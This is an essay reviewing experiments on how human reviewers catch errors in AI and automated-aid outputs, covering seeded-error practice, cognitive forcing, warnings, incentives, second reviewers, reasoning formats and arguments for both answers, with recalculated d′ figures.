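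Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Students trained this way later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they looked no more closely at the system when no alarm was showing. If AI review works the same way, a reviewer who practises on invented references will check references more carefully but may still overlook an important omission.

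Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested whether getting one wrong diagnosis helps people catch the next. The 88 engineering students first had to pass a test of finding faults without help, then used a newer version of the same simulation. Again, everyone was told that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it. Half of the students got a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. If they accepted it, the repair failed and the alarm stayed red. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

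Two of the 44 students who had met an early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20.4%). The published p-value is below .03, while Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a value just under .05. The effect is promising, but it is based on only 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis.

The early failure also led students to check more. In the groups that saw 20 correct diagnoses, students who had encountered a failure looked up 97.4% of the relevant information, compared with 92.0% for the others. This gap did not close over the session, even though the students who had encountered a failure gradually regained trust in the aid. They also didn't take significantly longer to make their decisions.

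Looking at the right information was not always enough. Six of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had skipped some of the information they needed. The other five had looked at all of it, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it was far too low. An employer who only logs whether reviewers open the source document would not detect this kind of failure.

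The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That may be true if "prevent" means "eliminate", but a reduction from 20% to under 5% would be well worthwhile.

Neither experiment measured how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so d′ can't be calculated. The students also had everything they needed to catch the errors, since they had hours of training in diagnosis and could check reliable readings with a click. Their main problem was that they didn't always use their training and the readings. Experiencing failures may help much less when reviewers lack the knowledge to recognise an error or have nothing to check the output against.

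### Learning where one system is weak

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) tested a way to teach people when to rely on a particular AI system. Participants practised on examples chosen by an algorithm and received feedback. The method assumes that people treat a new case like similar ones they remember, so each example should correct their reliance on the AI in cases like it.

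Around half of the people who received the teaching correctly identified where the AI went wrong, and their performance improved. The other half did not find this weak area, even though the lessons were designed to reveal it. Those who found it may have been more attentive or more able to begin with, so their improvement does not measure the effect of the teaching.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) builds on this method by putting the weak areas into words. The researchers first record how people do the task alone, and when they choose to use the AI's answer without any teaching. An algorithm then searches for groups of similar examples in which a simple rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would work better than people's existing habits:

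gain from a rule = sum over the group of (loss from the existing habit − loss from following the rule)

The loss measures how wrong the final answer is. A language model then describes each group in a sentence. The algorithm looks for examples that fit the description but lie outside the group, and examples inside the group that don't fit it, then prompts the model to write a more precise description.

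Each group becomes a short lesson. The learner answers one example while seeing the AI's output, then finds out whether they and the AI were right. Next, they see the rule, the description of the group, and how accurate people and the AI are on it, and can browse more examples. At the end, learners repeat any lessons they got wrong. In user studies on object detection and question answering, this teaching could make people and AI more accurate together, though this doesn't mean it usually does.

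Before the lessons, learners also read a card describing the system. In one task they had to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. The card gives average accuracy as 78% for the AI and 72% for people. It also lists the AI's accuracy as 90% on pictures with more than five traffic lights but only 62% on pictures with one to four. This breakdown is hard to use, because a person who can count the traffic lights already knows the answer. A weak area is worth teaching only if reviewers can recognise it before they know whether the output is right, as they could with night-time photographs or questions about local law.

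Finding the weak areas is also difficult. When the researchers simulated an AI and a human with known weak areas, the groups that the algorithm found matched those areas poorly, scoring between 0.02 and 0.17 on the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match. On real data the rules were somewhat more useful. A person who followed ten of them perfectly would have been wrong on 17.8% of the traffic-light pictures, compared with about 19% under rules from rival methods. On exam questions answered by a language model, the error rate would have been 45.3%, the same as under one of the simpler rival methods.

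What people learn about a system's weak areas may become outdated when its developer updates it, and feedback alone may not be enough to correct their knowledge. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people received immediate feedback on their performance while the reliability of the automation helping them changed between blocks of trials. Their trust did not follow these changes and fell in both groups. Trust is only a rough guide to what people will accept, but an employer would be wise to repeat the practice after an update instead of expecting reviewers to notice the difference.

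### Making errors more common

A short practice session in which perhaps half of the outputs are wrong, with feedback after each, could counteract the low-prevalence effect. In visual search experiments by Jeremy Wolfe's group, short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback raised both detection and false alarms, as would happen if people became more willing to report a target.

In the earlier example, where one output in ten was wrong, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 caught 84% of errors with a neutral criterion and 46% with the criterion that leads to the fewest mistakes. If practice moved the reviewer from that criterion to the neutral one, they would make between three and four more needless checks for each extra error caught.

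Reviewers should get feedback during the burst, because feedback on ordinary work, where errors are rare, can make them even more reluctant to flag errors. The effect will probably fade once errors are rare again, so employers would have to repeat the burst.

Seeding errors into live work can keep reviewers expecting them. Airport security software does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then telling the screener that the image was a test. An employer could add known errors to a stream of AI outputs in the same way, as long as someone removes them before they do harm. If seeding raised the share of wrong outputs from 1% to 5%, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who wants to make as few mistakes as possible would, in theory, catch 32% of errors instead of 10%. Their false alarm rate would rise from 0.05% to 0.7%.

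Practice on seeded errors would help reviewers catch real ones only if the seeded errors resembled them. If an employer seeds only wrong dates, reviewers may learn to look for wrong dates, just as the engineering students learned to watch for the one kind of failure they had met. Errors the system has actually made are therefore better material than invented ones. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, the early wrong diagnosis was in effect a single seeded error, and students were still checking more thoroughly after 20 more correct diagnoses. But those students were checking instrument readings, not AI-written text.

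Telling people a system's error rate may also affect their criterion. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people searched for underwater mines with an automated detector. When people did not know the detector's false alarm rate, their readiness to report a mine changed with that rate. People who knew the rate kept roughly the same criterion whether the rate was high or low, and trusted the detector more. A specific figure may therefore be more useful to reviewers than a general warning.

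### Learning from the AI's own answers

Practice with feedback requires correct answers, which can be expensive to obtain. Letting trainees learn from the AI is cheaper, but it can teach them the AI's mistakes as well as the subject.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, ran two preregistered experiments at a teaching hospital in China. The participants were master's students in medical sciences with no experience of reading scans. After a one-hour lecture, they attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, then judged whether the nodules in 30 chest scans were malignant. Surgery or three years of follow-up had established which nodules were malignant. The AI system was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

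The first experiment, with 336 students, randomly varied whether the AI's output appeared in the workshop and whether students could see it while diagnosing scans. The output included an outline of the nodule, its measurements and a probability of cancer. Students who never saw it were right on 68% of scans. Accuracy was 71% for those who saw it only in the workshop, 75% for those who saw it only while diagnosing, and 81% for those who saw it in both.

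After the workshop alone, which produced the three-point gain, students raised fewer false alarms but seemed to miss more cancers, although the increase in misses was not significant at the 5% level. Calculated from the group averages, their d′ for telling malignant from benign scans rose only from about 1.0 to 1.1, and they became less ready to call a scan malignant.

In the second experiment, all 240 students diagnosed the last 15 scans without help. Those who had seen the AI's output for the first 15 scans were right on 88% of the last 15, compared with 78% for students who had never seen it. The first group also caught more cancers, and more of their cancer diagnoses were right. Students whose workshop had included only the AI's outlines and probabilities reached 82%. The unaided scans were part of the same 30-scan test, so it is unknown how long the improvement lasted.

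These students became better at reading scans, but that doesn't mean they became better at catching the AI's errors. For the two groups in the first experiment that saw the AI's output while diagnosing, He and colleagues report how often students disagreed with it. The d′ in the last row is calculated from their figures using the standard formula.

| | AI while diagnosing only | AI in the workshop and while diagnosing |
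|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's wrong diagnoses (hit rate) | 67% | 65% |
| Rejected the AI's right diagnoses (false alarm rate) | 23% | 16% |
| d′ | 1.18 | 1.38 |

Seeing the AI's output in the workshop made students more willing to accept its correct diagnoses, but no better at rejecting its wrong ones. Their d′ rose because they raised fewer false alarms, which saves time but doesn't catch more of the AI's errors. The hit rate is based on only five scans.

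Having several people check each output may not solve the problem if they all learned in the same way. In a simulation by He and colleagues, panels of three students decided by majority vote. Panels of students who had seen the AI's output only in the workshop were right on 73% of scans, barely better than the same students working alone. If the students' mistakes had been independent, the panels would have reached 80%.

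In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of advice from an AI whose errors followed a pattern. 86 medical students diagnosed an invented disease by judging which of two colours was more common in an image of a tissue sample. After practising on 12 samples, half of the students classified 60 more with advice from a simulated AI, and the other half worked alone. The AI was right on 50 samples but misclassified all ten in which the colours were split 40/60 in one particular direction. Nobody told the students whether their answers were right. Both groups then classified 25 more samples without advice.

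| | AI advice at first | No AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the type the AI got wrong, during the advice phase | 35% | 1% |
| Errors on that type, after the advice stopped | 26% | 1% |
| Errors on other samples with a clear answer, after the advice stopped | 0% | 2% |
| Evenly split samples classified in line with the AI's error | 76% | 39% |

Students who had received the AI's advice kept making its mistake when they no longer had the advice. They also made the same mistake on evenly split samples, which they had never seen the AI classify. The differences are very large, but the statistical tests overstate the certainty of the results because they treat every answer as independent, although each student gave many. The averages do not show whether most students made the mistake occasionally or a minority adopted the AI's rule completely.

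Students with higher error rates on these samples during the advice phase tended to find the AI more helpful (correlation of 0.74) and to believe it was more accurate (0.51).

The lung cancer system and the simulated AI were both right 83% of the time, so overall accuracy cannot explain why students did better work after using the first but learned a mistake from the second. The lung cancer system was much more accurate than the novices who learned from it, and agreeing with it usually improved their answers. The students in the experiment by Vicente and colleagues could already do the task almost perfectly, and the simulated AI's errors were all on one type of sample, which made them easy to learn as a rule. Reviewers who practise on an AI's outputs can't tell which of these situations they are in unless the right answers come from another source.

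## Do warnings, checklists, forced reflection and incentives help?

An employer without known errors to use for practice can still warn reviewers, make them think before accepting an answer, give them a checklist, pay them for accuracy or ask a second person to check it. These measures give reviewers no new information about the answer, so they can help only with errors the reviewers were already able to find.

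In experiments, forcing people to think has made them accept fewer wrong AI answers. They have often rejected more correct ones too, and overall accuracy has barely changed.

### Making people think before they accept

*Cognitive forcing* is a procedure that makes the reviewer think before accepting an AI output. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors may have to pause before a diagnosis or explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely study each recommendation and instead follow or ignore the system based on a general idea of how good it is.

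The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else, a mistake that participants could catch by looking at the photograph.

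There were three cognitive forcing designs:

- Participants saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- Participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- Participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

Other participants saw the suggestion immediately, with a simple explanation of the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. In one version, they also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Another group had no AI.

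| | No AI | Simple explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient more than three times as often with cognitive forcing as with simple explanations, but they still did much worse than people who worked without AI.

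Cognitive forcing made no significant difference to accuracy over all the questions, so people must have lost accuracy on other questions. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, the share of people choosing the right ingredient fell from about 72% to 67%, which means the false alarm rate rose from about 28% to 33%. The hit rate rose from 36% to 52%. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.2 with simple explanations and 0.5 with cognitive forcing. The figures are rough, but they suggest that people became somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, as well as more suspicious.

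Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it had been wrong on one question in 20 instead of one in four, the same changes would have lowered overall accuracy by about four percentage points.

The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than waiting. A 30-second delay per output adds 50 minutes to a review of 100 outputs. In visual search, Jeremy Wolfe's group found that forcing people to slow down did not help them find rare targets.

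### Who liked it and who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people give the lowest ratings to the designs that help them most. Participants did rate cognitive forcing as more complex than simple explanations (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also rated it slightly lower on trust and preference, but those differences could be due to chance.

The rest of the evidence for this trade-off is correlational. When the AI was wrong, people did better with systems they trusted less and liked less. Part of this correlation may not come from the designs, because people who trust the AI tend to follow its wrong suggestions whatever the design.

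The benefit also seemed to depend on *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues split participants at the middle score. With cognitive forcing, high scorers got both choices right on 11% of the questions where the AI was wrong, up from 2%. Low scorers went from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts on the first step, noticing the AI's mistake (from 8% to 29% for high scorers and from 9% to 26% for low scorers). The researchers analysed the groups separately without testing whether the benefit differed between them, so the evidence for a difference is weak.

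This experiment's figures suggest that people with a high need for cognition are more likely to over-rely on AI, although *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* cites it for the opposite claim. With simple explanations, high scorers followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for low scorers. Low scorers were no better at finding the right ingredient, because they made more mistakes of their own.

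### Forced reflection on longer outputs

Having reviewers answer before seeing the AI's output is practical when the answer is a diagnosis or a grade, but it makes little sense for a 500-word report, because they would have to write the report themselves. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) instead tried questions about the AI's plan, the list of steps it proposes before it writes.

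In one experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, they rated how ready the plan and draft were to use, then rated the output again after a step that depended on their randomly assigned group. One group had to work out what assumption lay behind a step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and the control group just clicked "Proceed". Three of the five plans contained a planted flaw (an incorrect step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft.

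The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental load. Asking both questions brought no further benefit and may have done harm. Participants believed the what-if question was more helpful, so an employer who asked staff which question to use would have chosen the less effective one.

The experiment is a weak test of false alarms because only two plans were sound, and one of those was for a warm-up task, a 45-word library notice. The false alarm rate therefore depends largely on how people judged a single essay. Each type of flaw also appeared in only one task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the flaw from that of the task.

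None of the three designs in the 2021 experiment required people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the experiment as having done so. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether questions of that kind help. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work in which questions that made people reason about a language model's answer helped them recognise flawed claims.

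### Warnings and hidden answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared a plain warning with more elaborate designs. The 400 participants each answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and made two estimates of the number of beans in a jar. After answering alone, they saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was wrong on about half of the logic questions.

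One randomly assigned group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw it with a disclaimer telling them to verify the information. A third saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out. The fourth saw the advice with highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was higher, which is a form of added information. The table covers only cases where the advice disagreed with the person's first answer. For the estimates, it counts people as relying on the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

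| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Answer left implicit | Uncertain words highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: over-reliance | 56% | 44% | 37% | 38% |
| Logic: under-reliance | 34% | 29% | 42% | 48% |
| Logic: d′ | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Estimates: over-reliance | 61% | 53% | 45% | 58% |
| Estimates: under-reliance | 20% | 26% | 55% | 20% |
| Estimates: d′ | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

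On the logic questions, only the disclaimer reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is surprising because the same disclaimer appeared on right and wrong advice, so it gave no information about which to doubt. It may have prompted people to check the reasoning. That would also fit the lack of improvement in d′ on the estimates, since people can't check a bean count from a photograph.

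The disclaimer's apparent effect may also have been luck. Each group gave fewer than 90 relevant answers when the advice was right and about as many when it was wrong. Bo and colleagues appear to have used one-sided tests, since they report a p-value of .5 for two groups with identical rates, where a two-sided test would give about 1. Their main evidence for the disclaimer is a p-value of .04, which would be about .08 on the usual two-sided test.

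On the estimates, leaving the answer implicit cut over-reliance by 16 percentage points, more than any other design. But people also ignored more than half of the advice that would have helped them, and their d′ fell to zero. The published p-value for this rise in under-reliance is .17, which seems too high for such a large gap. If any move towards the advice counts as reliance, under-reliance rose from 9% to 33% (p < .001). This design also took the most time. Relative to their time on the first answer, people spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the plain-advice group did. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people did not think the remaining calculation was worth the effort.

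Everyone in this experiment answered before seeing the advice, yet the plain-advice group still followed 56% of the wrong advice on the logic questions. Answering first therefore leaves a lot of over-reliance in place. People's confidence didn't protect them either, because on the logic questions it rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after a right one.

The disclaimer is the easiest of these measures to add, and it took participants little extra time. But they saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues caution that people learn to ignore a warning that never changes. In the spacecraft simulation by Bahner and colleagues, most students who had only been warned still overlooked the first fault the aid missed.

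### When flagging an error means more work

Review forms often make it easier to accept an output than to reject it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested the effect of this in an experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (2025; published in the Harvard Data Science Review in 2026). They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants saw a table and a claim, such as that the company's emissions of a certain type were 533 tonnes in 2020, and marked the claim as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the claims themselves and modelled the errors on those that language models make in this task.

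Participants checked ten tables. The experiment varied three things independently, which produced eight groups:

- People who marked a claim as incorrect either did or did not have to type in the right value.
- The AI's first three claims were either all right or all wrong.
- Participants either could or could not win a bonus for accuracy.

The scores come from the last seven tables, of which four had a wrong claim.

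Participants who had to type in the right value flagged fewer claims, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% (p = .028), though the difference disappeared after adjusting for personal characteristics and time spent. The extra work made people more reluctant to flag claims, but there was little sign that it made their judgement worse. In their summary, Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors and leave out the reduction in false alarms.

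False alarms may have dropped because the typing was a kind of cognitive forcing. Someone who has to supply a better number must look for one, and may find that the AI's number was right. The experiment can't show whether this happened.

The extra work of correcting flagged errors is still harmful if missing an error is much worse than checking needlessly. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, but they did not test this. An employer could also make accepting an output as much work as flagging an error, for instance by asking reviewers to point to the cell that supports the figure.

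The accuracy of the first three claims made no meaningful difference to how people treated the rest. By contrast, students in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues checked more thoroughly after an early failure. Their repair did not work, which showed them that the aid had failed. In the emissions task, nobody told participants which claims were wrong, so those who had accepted the early errors had no reason to become more careful.

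### Bonuses and accountability

The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy, on the errors people missed or on their false alarms. It was a weak incentive, however. Only the most accurate 10% received it, and it was worth £0.75 on top of the basic £1.95, so the average participant could expect to gain less than 8 pence. Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants were already doing their best. The results for different types of error support this:

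| Type of claim | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong: spelling mistake, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Wrong: figure taken from another year or emissions category | about 77% |
| Wrong: figure breaks the rules on what counts | 31% |
| Right, but hard to recognise without specialist knowledge | 21% |

People caught most of the errors that they could find by looking carefully. They did badly on errors that required an understanding of emissions accounting, which a bonus would not have given them. Accuracy differed by about 60 percentage points between the easiest and hardest claims, while the extra typing changed overall accuracy by at most two points.

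Payment may work better when lack of effort is the problem. *Is That Clear?* cites earlier research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when checking it was more worthwhile. An employer can make checking more worthwhile by raising the reward or by making the check quicker. Reviewers with strict productivity targets may need quicker checks more than higher rewards.

Reviewers may also try harder if they have to answer for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested this with an imperfect automated aid in a simulated flight task. People showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Participants could check the aid against more reliable instruments, which reviewers of AI-written text often lack. It also matters what reviewers are accountable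 for, because one who is blamed for every missed error but not for needless checks has a good reason to flag everything.

### Sceptical reviewers

Beck and colleagues found that participants' attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of accuracy. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but raised more false alarms.

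These results don't show that making reviewers sceptical would make them more accurate. The researchers randomly assigned the typing, the early errors and the bonus, but they could not assign attitudes. The survey came before the task, so the task can't have shaped the survey answers. But sceptics may have had more education, more experience with tables of figures or more patience, any of which could explain their results. Adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task does not rule this out.

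The mix of claims also favoured suspicious people, since four of the seven scored claims were wrong. A reviewer who flags 60% of wrong claims and 30% of right ones is as good at telling them apart as a more suspicious reviewer who flags 70% and 40% (both have a d′ of about 0.78). With four wrong claims in seven, the more suspicious reviewer judges 66% of claims correctly and the other 64%. If only one claim in ten is wrong, the more suspicious reviewer judges 61% correctly and the other 69%.

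Experiments that tried to change people's attitudes have had discouraging results. The Estonian lesson on ChatGPT's failures led students to reject significantly more right answers but not significantly more wrong ones. An employer could still choose reviewers by their attitudes, because this only requires scepticism to predict accuracy, but would first need to check that it does so at their own system's error rate.

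### Checklists

A checklist item is useful only if wrong outputs fail it more often than right ones, so "Does every reference exist?" is better than "Have you reviewed this carefully?" Buçinca and colleagues count checklists as a form of cognitive forcing. They cite medical studies in which measures used at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias in advance. In those studies, doctors were making their own diagnoses rather than reviewing an AI's.

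The emissions experiment shows that displaying a list is not enough. The bottom of every screen listed the conditions for a valid figure: it had to cover the whole company, be an absolute value, be in tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, and fit the definition of its emissions category. Participants still caught only 31% of the errors that broke these rules. Everyone saw the list, so the result can't show whether it helped. Participants also did not have to go through it item by item. But having to tick off each item would not make it easier to apply, and some items, such as whether a figure covers the whole company, can be difficult for someone who does not know the subject.

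### A second human reviewer

Adding a second reviewer could in theory improve both rates, as long as the two make their mistakes independently. A reviewer who flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones has a d′ of 1.53. If a second, equally good reviewer checks the same answers and the employer investigates anything either of them flags, the hit rate rises to 84%, the false alarm rate rises to 19%, and the pair's d′ is about 1.87. This requires twice the reviewing time.

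Two people who read the same output are likely to miss the same errors, because a falsehood can read just as fluently to both. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. In visual search, working in pairs did not solve the problem of people missing rare targets. A second reviewer may also try less hard because someone else is checking, or defer to a colleague's verdict if they can see it. Employers can at least prevent this deference by having the two reviewers work separately and compare verdicts afterwards.

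The method of combining reviewers' verdicts also matters. If each reviewer has only a 31% chance of catching an error, as with a broken accounting rule in the emissions task, three independent reviewers who decide by majority vote would catch it 23% of the time. Investigating every answer that any of the three flags would catch it 67% of the time, but would also produce many more false alarms. A single reviewer who knows the accounting rules might do better than the three would with either method.

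## Does giving reviewers more information about each answer help?

Reviewers who can't tell whether an answer is right may do better with more information, such as the AI's reasoning, the case for the opposite answer, a source, a confidence score or another model's criticism. Unlike a warning or a forced pause, this information could help people who lack the knowledge to find an error themselves.

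As with a lesson or a checklist, extra information helps reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones only if it differs between the two in a way they can recognise.

Giving reviewers more information has had mixed results in experiments. Arguments for both sides helped people when the model was wrong, and a traffic-light signal based on other models' ratings raised physicians' diagnostic scores. Confidence scores made people more accurate overall, but when the AI was confident, people did worse than if they had followed it. More elaborate reasoning and AI-written research questions had no clear benefit.

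### Six ways of showing the reasoning

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether the layout of a model's reasoning affects how well people find errors in it. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic problems, logic problems and factual questions in six formats:

- a direct answer, without any instruction to reason
- step-by-step reasoning
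- several separate attempts and a majority vote
- a plan, then its execution
- a series of smaller questions, each building on the last
- a general template for that type of problem, applied to the case

The researchers kept 27 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then planted one error, either a miscalculation or a false premise, in each of 42 solutions. For the error-finding task, each of 50 people recruited from university classes saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. They had to pick the faulty step, say there was no error, or say they couldn't tell.

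The d′ values below are calculated from the published rates.

| Format | Errors detected | Right step, among those who picked one | False alarms | d′ | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 96% | 60% | 13% | 2.9 | 6% |
| Step by step | 92% | 95% | 8% | 2.8 | 22% |
| Majority vote | 93% | 73% | 13% | 2.7 | 0% |
| Plan | 96% | 57% | 19% | 2.6 | 26% |
| Smaller questions | 92% | 90% | 21% | 2.2 | 22% |
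| Template | 96% | 52% | 17% | 2.7 | 14% |

The format made almost no difference to how many errors people detected, but it mattered more for whether they could locate the error. Of the 22 people who picked a step in a flawed step-by-step solution, 21 picked the right one, compared with 12 of 21 for plans (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ .004).

Someone who picks the wrong step may have sensed that something was wrong, or may have raised a false alarm about a solution that happened to contain an error elsewhere. Either way, they would have corrected the wrong step. The detection figures are also generous because they count "I cannot determine" as a detection.

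Lim and colleagues also warn that the preferred formats caused more false alarms, but this is much less certain. Reviewers raised five false alarms on 24 correct solutions with smaller questions, the highest rate, and two on 26 with step-by-step reasoning, the lowest. That gap could easily be due to chance (p of about .24).

People voted for plans slightly more often than for step-by-step reasoning (13 votes against 11), even though they were much worse at locating errors in plans. A plan shows how a solution is organised, which may make it feel easier to evaluate, but it doesn't show which steps the answer depends on. People agreed less on which step was most important for plans, smaller questions and templates than for step-by-step reasoning or direct answers. They also found plans harder to understand than step-by-step reasoning (3.6 against 4.1 on a five-point scale). Errors may also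 be harder to locate in plans because this format goes through the solution twice, so readers have to decide whether the fault is in the plan or in how it was carried out.

Their impressions were partly right. Smaller questions got the most votes for making errors easy to locate, and people picked the right step in 19 of the 26 flawed solutions in that format (73%), a higher share than in any other format except step-by-step reasoning.

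Real reviewers would probably catch far fewer errors than these participants did, because about half of the solutions here contained an error and seeing the same problem six times gave participants several chances to work out the right solution. Only two of the formats included errors from the factual questions, so some of the differences between formats may be due to the type of question.

Radiologists also seem to do best with step-by-step reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a news report, describes an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues (2026) in which this format led to the most accurate diagnoses and to more appropriate reliance on the model. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

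Visible reasoning can also make people less inclined to check an answer. On another problem, Lim and colleagues asked participants whether they would verify the reasoning before using it in a real decision, on a scale from 1 (definitely) to 5 (no). The average was 1.8 for direct answers and between 2.3 and 2.6 for the other formats. They also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which explanations made people rely more on incorrect answers.

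### Arguments for both answers

An explanation usually supports the answer the model has given. Also showing reviewers the best case for the alternative might make them less likely to look only for evidence that the model is right, a habit known as *confirmation bias*.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with 192 online participants. Each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Few people know much about these subjects, and participants were right only 55% of the time on their own.

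They then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, without consulting any other source. The researchers had told them that the model was usually, but not always, right. Its initial answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Before questioning the model, half of the participants, chosen at random, read an argument it had written for each of the two options.

After talking to the model, participants answered 71% of the questions correctly, lower than the 75% they would have scored by accepting its initial answers. The model was initially wrong on one question per person, and 72 of the 192 participants (37.5%) got that question right. Combined with the overall accuracy, this implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, for a d′ of about 0.6.

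Even this may overstate how well people detected errors. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model switched to arguing for the right answer, so the person only had to agree. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in the model's replies, worked out the answer from information in those replies, or both. Looking for contradictions wouldn't work against a model that defends a wrong answer consistently.

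The arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong (p < .001), although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them. If the whole difference came from the quarter of questions that the model got wrong, the arguments raised accuracy on those questions by about 16 percentage points.

A benefit of that size would be valuable but hard to detect in an overall score when the model is usually right. The planned tests showed no significant overall gain, but the trial was too small to rule one out.

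It is less clear that the arguments made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who read them moved less towards the model's answer, and a planned test found no significant difference in this effect between right and wrong answers (p = .48). They also gave less accurate probabilities than the group without arguments, because they trusted the model less and it was usually right.

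Recchia and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Kenton and colleagues (2024) that used weaker language models as judges. Showing both sides improved the judges' accuracy when the stronger model was wrong but reduced it when the stronger model was right. The experiment with people found no such reduction.

Half of the participants also knew that they could earn a £6 bonus, but this made no significant difference. This is weak evidence about whether paying reviewers for accuracy helps, because the bonus didn't depend on their answers. Nobody earned the bonus, which required questioning the model so effectively that GPT-3.5, by imitating the participant's approach, improved its score on similar questions by at least ten percentage points.

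### Looking things up

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and let them search the internet. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on the same kinds of subject over several weeks. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

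Half of them also received a list of GPT-4-written questions that they could research to check its answer. The list made no significant difference. Participants were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it, so neither group beat the model.

The lists may not have helped because many of the suggested questions weren't useful. Experts judged that only about 40% of them were likely to help a non-expert find the right answer. For example, one task in the study was to choose the better Lojban translation of a sentence about someone who could do nothing but cry at a funeral. The two options differed by only one word, *klaku* in one and *krixa* in the other. GPT-4 rightly suggested looking up both words. But it also suggested checking whether the opening phrase means "At the funeral, I", which can't help because the phrase appears in both options.

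The lists may even have made people worse at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. People who had the lists gained less confidence in the right answers, but the lists did not reduce people's confidence in the wrong ones.

Doing research made both groups more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, and suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. But a wrong answer can contain many true claims. For example, confirming the opening phrase of the Lojban sentence verifies part of the explanation but doesn't help someone tell which option is right.

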